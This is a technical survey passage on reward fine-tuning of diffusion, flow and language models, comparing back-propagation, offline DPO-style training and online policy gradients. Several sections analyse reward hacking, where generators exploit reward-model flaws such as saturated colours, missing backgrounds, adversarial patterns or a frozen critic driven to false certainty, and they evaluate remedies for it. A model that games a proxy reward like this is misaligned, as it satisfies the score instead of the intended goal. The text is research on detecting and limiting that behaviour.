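The ordinary penalty can also block real improvements. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked them to draw ten. Accuracy was 1% for the original model, 9% for a model trained with a strong penalty, 28% for one trained with no penalty, and 38% for one trained with GARDO.

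### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's remedy targets the reward gradient itself. For each generated image, they find a nearby image that scores worse and train on the reward there. Moving a small distance $\rho$ against the gradient gives approximately

$$r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|}\right)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

so training on the left-hand side amounts to maximising the reward minus a penalty for sharpness. A gain that disappears when the image changes slightly now counts for less. They do the same with the generator's weights, moving them a little in the direction that lowers the reward before computing the update. The reward model needs no retraining, but each update needs an extra gradient calculation to find these changes.

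They added the method to four kinds of back-propagation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 as the reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1, flattened | PickScore | PickScore, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

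AlignProp scored higher than the original model on HPSv2.1 but lower on PickScore, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With flattening, it scored well above the original model on both. ReFL and DRTune improved both scores even without flattening, and adding it made little difference.

The training reward also rose in every row, so the table doesn't show how the images compare at equal reward. Flattening seems to make training more effective in general, since a remedy that worked only by restraining the generator would normally lower the reward. Its effect on drift, measured by FID, was mixed. It brought ReFL's images closer to the original model's (76.4 to 48.7) but moved DRTune's slightly further away (88.8 to 92.9). A human comparison with 17 annotators also supported the method, although Kim and Sim consider it too small for firm conclusions.

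### Stopping early and scaling back

Early stopping works when the model improves before it starts exploiting the reward. In the Diffusion-DRF experiments, the best checkpoint came at step 500 with VideoAlign and at step 1,500 with the many-question reward. With PickScore, even the best checkpoint was worse than the original model, so early stopping couldn't have produced an improvement. The reward usually keeps rising during training, so a developer needs human judgments or an independent metric to decide when to stop.

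Scaling back the changes made by fine-tuning can sometimes rescue a model that has trained for too long. One way is to shrink the LoRA weights. If the changes are small, this moves the network's predictions partway back towards the original model's.

DeRaDiff does this with the predictions themselves. At each denoising step it runs both networks and averages their predicted means:

$$\mu=(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,\mu_{\text{tuned}},\qquad\lambda=\frac{\beta_{\text{trained}}}{\beta_{\text{wanted}}}$$

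This simple form holds when both networks use the same noise level. The developer sets $\lambda$ to 0.25 to make the over-tuned model at $\beta=500$ behave like one trained at $\beta=2000$. The formula would be exact for the finished images if the developer could mix the two networks' full probability distributions, but mixing one step at a time is an approximation.

Manujith and colleagues used their SDXL models with lower $\beta$ to imitate those with higher $\beta$, testing all 15 pairs among six models. The imitation's mean PickScore differed from that of the model trained at the higher $\beta$ by 0.0004 on average and 0.0011 at most. The gap between the models trained at $\beta = 500$ and $\beta = 2000$ was 0.0040, so the correction recovered most of the lost score. Some images still looked different from those of the retrained model.

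DeRaDiff avoids the roughly 336 GPU-hours of training that each new value of $\beta$ would otherwise take, but it doubles the number of network calls needed to generate an image. Scaling a LoRA needs no extra calls, and DeRaDiff's results are indirect evidence that it should work similarly. Both methods shrink every change that training made, so they reduce real improvements along with reward hacking.

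### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards helps when an image that exploits one of them scores badly on another. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, adding HPS to the GenEval reward restored the missing backgrounds and improved the composition. This delayed hacking but did not prevent it, and the researchers still recommend early stopping. Combining rewards also slowed progress on each one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.92 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1 when trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, compared with 0.98 and 0.364 when trained on each of those two rewards alone.

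Combining rewards doesn't correct faults that all of them miss. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector and still got saturated colours and distorted objects, because neither reward reliably penalises them. They then built ArtifactReward by asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and automatically refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of their test pairs.

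Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism score on WISE, an image benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Training on HPS alone had already raised the realism score from the untuned model's 0.36, so a model can exploit its reward and still improve in some respects.

The ablation in *Diffusion-DRF* gives the clearest numbers for back-propagation. Training on questions about just one of the prompt, visual quality or physics left the model below the original model's score of 53.0. Training on any two raised the score to between 53.2 and 53.9, and training on all three raised it to 55.4.

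### Do the families differ at equal reward?

Methods with the same KL-regularised objective would show the same amount of reward hacking if they all reached its optimum. In practice, they stop at different distances from the optimum and approach it differently, so they can produce different images with the same average reward.

Offline training is plausibly less prone to reward hacking than back-propagation because it learns from a fixed set of images. If an exploit appears in one in 1,000 of the reference model's images and the dataset has 16 images per prompt, most prompts will have no example of it to favour. Back-propagation can still create the exploit by following the reward gradient. However, a fixed dataset doesn't protect against exploits it already contains, and offline-trained models can combine features from different images in new ways.

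Few tests compare methods at similar reward, and none of those compares offline training with back-propagation. Offline GDRO and online Flow-GRPO reached similar text scores, but people preferred GDRO's images. In Shen and colleagues' test, ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO had nearly equal HPSv2.1 scores and similarly poor human ratings. This suggests little difference between using reward gradients and using only reward scores, although all three methods had gained very little reward.

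Methods within the same family can also differ widely, as Yan and colleagues found when they compared two policy-gradient methods at the same aesthetic score. The evidence so far shows that back-propagation reaches high rewards faster, but not that its images are worse than another method's at the same reward.

A decisive experiment would tune one generator on one differentiable reward, separately with an offline method, an online policy gradient and back-propagation. Every run would use the same prompts, LoRA size and guidance. The offline method would train on images from the original generator, scored or ranked by the reward model. Each method would need several random seeds and penalty strengths, because a single setting could favour one method.

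The researchers would save checkpoints often and compare them at fixed levels of reward on new prompts, regardless of the number of training steps. The highest level would have to be one the offline method can reach. At each level, people who don't know which method made an image would judge its quality and how well it matches the prompt. The researchers would also measure diversity within and between prompts, and count visible faults. Reliably detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes about 800 independent comparisons, far more than most existing user studies collected.

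Selecting the highest-reward images from many samples of the untuned generator would make a useful control. The original model can produce all of these images, so if they show the same faults as the tuned models' images at the same reward, the faults come from the reward model rather than the training method. If quality falls equally for every family of methods as the reward rises, the families differ only in speed, and early stopping should work for all of them. If back-propagation's images are worse at the same reward, the gradient is probably leading it to errors in the reward model that the other methods miss.

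Adding a little noise to the finished images and scoring them again would help identify reward gains that come from adversarial patterns. Those gains should mostly disappear, while gains from saturated colour or a missing background should remain.

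## Text generators and rewards without gradients

Back-propagation requires a differentiable path from the reward to the generator's weights. Image diffusion models and reward models like HPSv2 are differentiable. Gradients can't pass through a language model's choice of each word, however, because that choice is discrete. Many useful rewards, such as a count of the objects in a picture, also provide no gradient. Offline training needs only scores or rankings, so it works with both language models and these rewards.

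### Why choosing a token breaks the path

At each position, a language model computes a number $\ell_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. One way to sample from these is to add random noise to each logit and take the largest total:

$$k=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+g_i),\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, each token wins exactly as often as its softmax probability says it should.

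Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. The logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, which are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If we add noise of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the totals are −0.49, −0.80 and −1.91. A has the highest total, so it is selected and the reward is 1.

B would have earned a higher reward, but raising its logit by 0.01 changes nothing, because the model still picks A. Once the increase passes 0.31, the model picks B and the reward jumps from 1 to 2. The reward's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

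If an image sampler's random noise stays fixed, a small change in the weights slightly changes each denoising step, and therefore the pixels and the score, without any such jumps.

Even for text, the average reward over all possible samples has a gradient. In the example, the average is 1.1, and its derivative with respect to each logit is $p_i(r_i-1.1)$, which gives −0.05, 0.27 and −0.22. Computing this requires the reward of every possible output. That is easy with three tokens, but a 64-token answer from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{288}$ possibilities.

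Online policy gradients estimate the slope from samples instead. With the average reward as a baseline, sampling A changes the three logits in proportion to −0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The update correctly lowers A's logit, but it also raises the logit of C, the worst token, because A's score contains no information about the other two tokens.

### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimates

The usual way round the break is to replace the choice with a blend. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but swaps the maximum for a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

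$$\tilde y_i=\frac{e^{(\ell_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

With the same noise as before, $\tau=1$ gives a blend of 51% A, 37% B and 12% C, and $\tau=0.1$ gives 96% A and 4% B. The reward model receives the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the network, mixed in these proportions. Every step from the logits to the reward is now smooth, so the reward gradient can reach the logits.

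However, the gradient is biased because the reward model scores a blend of tokens and was trained only on real text. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a real token, but the gradient is then close to zero for most draws and very large when two tokens nearly tie.

A straight-through estimate uses the real token in the forward pass and the blend's gradient in the backward pass:

$$y=\text{onehot}(k)+\tilde y-\mathrm{sg}(\tilde y)$$

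The reward model now scores real text. If its slopes happen to match the true differences between the tokens, the update at $\tau=1$ is −0.13 for A, 0.28 for B and −0.15 for C. A single sample of A therefore raises B and lowers C.

That depends on a straight-line prediction. The method uses the reward model's slope at A to estimate what B would score:

$$r(B)\approx r(A)+\nabla r(A)\cdot(e_B-e_A)$$

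where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two embeddings. Words can be far apart in this space, and the reward may curve a good deal in between. If the slope wrongly suggests that B is worse than A, the update lowers B. Averaging over more samples won't remove an error of this kind, because it is systematic. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses reward gradients to choose words during generation, and reports that they can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning.

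### Reward gradients tested on language models

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) back-propagated a reward through Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to train it to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward model was another Qwen3-4B with a sentiment classifier on top, because the two networks need the same vocabulary to process the same blend of tokens. Each run made 250 updates to a LoRA, with continuations of up to 64 tokens. REINFORCE in the table is the basic online policy gradient.

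| Method | Reward on test prompts | Spread of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| PPO | 0.510 | – |

The straight-through version scored clearly higher on reward, but the test used the same reward model as the training, and nobody checked whether the reviews read well. It also drifted much further from the original model, reaching a KL divergence of 10 to 12 while REINFORCE stayed near zero, so its higher reward may come partly from stronger optimisation.

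The gradient figures are also less informative than they look, because a small spread could simply mean that the gradients were small. The plain Gumbel-softmax gradient varied over a thousand times more than the policy gradient and occasionally exploded, although Nel argues that relaxed gradients should vary less. Nel had planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 during training, but it had only reached about 1.8 when the runs ended, so the experiment provides little evidence about the less biased, low-temperature setting.

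*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient only to suggest changes. Qwen3-14B writes eight tokens to connect the beginning of a story to a later passage, and the reward is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the result. One backward pass estimates the effect of replacing any token with any other, using the same straight-line prediction as above. The method then scores the most promising replacements exactly, so a wrong prediction wastes some computation but can't give a bad answer a high score. Finally, it keeps the replacements that beat the original and makes an ordinary GRPO update.

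The gradient contains useful information. In a test before training, replacements chosen by gradient improved the best answer in each group more than those chosen by any other rule, while random replacements didn't help. The method also excluded tokens to which the model assigned very low probability.

Renard and colleagues compared training on four answers plus four replacements per prompt with plain GRPO on eight answers, so both methods scored eight texts exactly. Over five runs each, their method produced better best-of-eight answers and more variety, but about the same average reward. The gradient seems to have helped the model find occasional excellent answers more than it improved typical ones.

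### Offline reinforcement learning for text

Offline training only has to compute the probability of a stored answer, which changes smoothly with the weights. An ordinary language model computes this probability exactly, so text methods don't need the approximations in Diffusion-DPO. Masked diffusion models, which fill in many tokens in parallel, are an exception. Lamba and colleagues explain that these models often provide only a bound or a noisy estimate of an answer's probability. LLaDA 1.5, one such model, uses preference training designed to reduce that noise.

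In some of the early work, from 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations, taking rewards from signals such as the sentiment of people's replies. They used Q-learning, which predicts the total future reward of each possible next word. These predictions, like those of Diffusion-QL's critic, can be far too high for choices missing from the recorded conversations. Jaques and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty that kept the chatbot close to a pretrained language model.

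Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids relying on predictions for unrecorded words during training. Alongside the value $Q(s,a)$ of adding token $a$ to the text $s$, it learns a value $V(s)$ for the text so far, using a lopsided squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\big|\eta-\mathbb{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

At $\eta=0.9$, the loss penalizes setting $V$ too low nine times as heavily as setting it too high by the same amount, so $V$ settles near the value of the best continuations in the data. During generation, ILQL multiplies a language model's probability for each token by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. At $\beta=4$, this factor is about 7 for a token whose $Q$ is 0.5 above $V$ and 1 for a token whose $Q$ equals $V$.

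DPO has since become the usual offline method. It treats the whole answer as one action, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of half-written text. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to train research agents, for which online reinforcement learning is expensive. The agent attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

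Other methods learn from individually scored answers, such as those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct reward optimisation (DRO) starts from the same formula as DPO but can't cancel $\log Z(c)$ without a second answer, so it trains another network to estimate that term. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) instead estimates it from the stored answers to the same prompt, and reports better results than DRO on Flan-T5 models. This method needs several answers per prompt, which thumbs-up data often lacks. If a prompt has only one stored answer, the reward cancels out and the target probability is 1, whether the answer was good or bad.

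### Offline and online training under the same conditions

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained language models with the same loss on fixed and fresh samples, as the PRDP test did with image models. A large preference model, used in place of people, labelled the pairs in four public datasets and later judged the trained models. The offline run trained directly on those pairs. The online run fitted a smaller preference model to them and used it to label new answers from the model in training. Both runs used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair.

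Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Both runs started from the same labels, so the online run had no extra information about what the judge preferred.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model generated new answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on everyday requests, where a reward model ranked the responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

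| Training | New answers | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the best gain on maths and slightly under half on everyday requests. On maths, refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. A developer can therefore generate answers in large batches and still get most of the benefit of fresh samples.

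Fresh samples don't guarantee a better result, though. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao et al., 2025) compared methods on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Offline DPO won 67%, 81% and 78% of comparisons with reference answers, and online DPO won 78%, 90% and 84%. PPO, which is also online, won only 66%, 73% and 82%. The paper's own method, a reward-weighted regression on fresh samples, did best, with 98%, 93% and 86%. Length may have affected the judgements, because online DPO's answers on the helpfulness task were more than twice as long as offline DPO's.

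Reward weighting succeeded here despite doing poorly in several image tests. The exact likelihood, the fresh samples, and an extra term that keeps the model near its reference may have contributed.

### Why fresh samples help

One explanation is data coverage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods like DPO need data covering the full range of possible answers to guarantee reaching the best model, while online methods need only partial coverage.

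Tang and colleagues tested this by saving everything an online run had generated, shuffling it, and training a new model on it offline. The new model was trained on the same answers as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than a model trained offline in the ordinary way. Shuffling the samples only slightly did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' result with slightly old samples. Coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the order of the samples matters too.

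*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theory that could explain this. If each batch is large enough, an update brings the model closer to its target, so the next batch covers the target better and makes the following update more accurate. Shuffling breaks that sequence, even though the answers stay the same.

Better answers didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs from a finished online model, and the result was only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when the answers came from a model close to the one being trained. The gap also remained with other loss functions and larger models, so neither DPO-style losses nor small networks seem to be its main cause.

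Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point to the separate preference model that online methods use. When they trained one on the same pairs as DPO, from the same starting network, it predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. This difference in accuracy could explain part of the gap in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but it can't explain the gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, where the offline and online runs used the same verifier or reward model to choose pairs.

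### Closing the gap

Zhang and colleagues use the preference model to improve offline training. Their method, DP3O, replaces the certain label in the DPO loss with a softer target,

$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's probability that the chosen answer is better. If $\hat p=0.65$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 0.825. Training then stops widening the gap in implicit reward at 1.55, whereas a certain label would push it up indefinitely.

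The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, with another reward model used to label the data and evaluate the results. The last two columns show the results with some of the labels flipped.

| Method | Average win rate | Training hours | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 2.67 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

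Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels it closes only about half the gap. With noisy labels, DP3O does better than iterative DPO. Iterative DPO treats the preference model's choices as certain, so a poor preference model introduces errors in every round. At 45% noise, training on fresh samples produced a far worse model than offline training did.

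*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on labels from a weaker model. It suggests that online DPO may give poor results in this setting unless the reward model keeps up with the changing generator.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also describes, applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and computes a KL penalty on fresh answers. The fresh answers need no labels, and the penalty limits how far the model drifts on answers that the stored pairs don't cover.

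### Rewards with no slope

Some rewards give no usable gradient, even for an image generator. Suppose the prompt asks for four wolves, and an object detector finds wolves with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.45. If only detections above 0.5 count, the total is three and the reward is 0. Making the fourth wolf slightly clearer leaves the reward at 0, so the gradient is zero. A reward that compares the letters recognised in an image with the requested ones has the same problem, and a human vote has no formula to differentiate.

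Sometimes a developer can remove the threshold and use the underlying confidences, which vary smoothly. The four confidences add up to 3.10, and raising that total towards four would make the faint wolf clearer. But the new reward has a flaw that the counter lacked, because the confidences of eight half-recognisable wolves, at 0.5 each, also add up to four.

### Learned substitutes and their errors

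When a reward provides no gradient, a developer can train a network to predict the reward and use that network's gradient to train the generator. Preference reward models such as ImageReward already predict human preferences in this way.

*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) applies the idea to speech. Its language model produces speech tokens, which a separate system turns into sound. A recognition network predicts the text from the tokens, and a Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass from this network to the language model. The method doesn't have to generate audio to compute the reward, but it can't detect faults that arise when the tokens are turned into sound.

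*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides the most detailed test. Its text generator is a flow model with 105 million parameters that denoises all the word embeddings together and picks tokens only at the end. Within the generator, gradients are therefore blocked only where the finished embeddings become text. The reward provides no gradient either, because it comes from a program that accepts or rejects a puzzle solution. Han and colleagues get around both obstacles by using a critic, a network that takes partly denoised embeddings and predicts the chance that the program will accept the answer. The critic's gradient then passes back through one denoising step.

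The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Countdown and Game24 are arithmetic puzzles, and in Knights and Knaves the model has to work out who is lying.

| Generator and training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model, supervised | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| Flow model, policy gradient | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| Flow model, critic's gradient | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |
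| GPT-2, supervised | 45.1 | 0.8 | 92.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-2, policy gradient | 60.9 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 46.7 |

For the flow model, the critic's gradient worked better than the policy gradient on every puzzle. But on both arithmetic puzzles, GPT-2, an ordinary token-by-token model of similar size, improved more with policy gradients than the flow model did with the critic's gradient.

Han and colleagues' measurements suggest why. They split a set of Game24 rollouts in half and checked whether the average gradients from the two halves agreed. The critic's gradients agreed at 256 rollouts and GPT-2's policy gradients at 1,024, but the flow model's policy gradients still looked like noise at 2,048. Each denoising step adds random noise to many values, which makes it hard to tell which changes helped, while GPT-2 makes one choice per token. Language models that write token by token may therefore lose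 less than image generators would by doing without reward gradients.

A substitute such as the critic can supply the missing gradient, but the developer still has to keep running the original check on fresh samples. When Han and colleagues stopped updating the critic during training, the share of Game24 puzzles solved rose to 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached certainty. When they regularly updated it on new answers checked by the real program, the final share was 57.5%.

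### Which methods fit which generator and reward

| Generator | Reward | Offline training | Direct reward back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or video diffusion or flow model | Differentiable network | Usable | Usable directly |
| Image or video diffusion or flow model | Object counter, text check or human votes | Usable | Needs a smooth or learned substitute |
| Token-by-token text model | Network with the same vocabulary | Usable, with exact probabilities | Possible with a biased gradient |
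| Token-by-token text model | Program, human votes or network with another vocabulary | Usable, with exact probabilities | Needs a learned substitute as well as a biased gradient |
| Text model that denoises embeddings | Program that checks the finished text | Possible in principle, with approximate probabilities | Needs a learned critic |

Online policy gradients work for every row of the table, but they are slow when the reward comes from human votes and can be noisy, as the flow model's results show. Whether a reward can be back-propagated through a generator depends on how the generator produces its output, not on whether that output is text or images. Janus-Pro, for example, makes images by picking one token at a time, so back-propagating a reward through it meets the same obstacle as with text.
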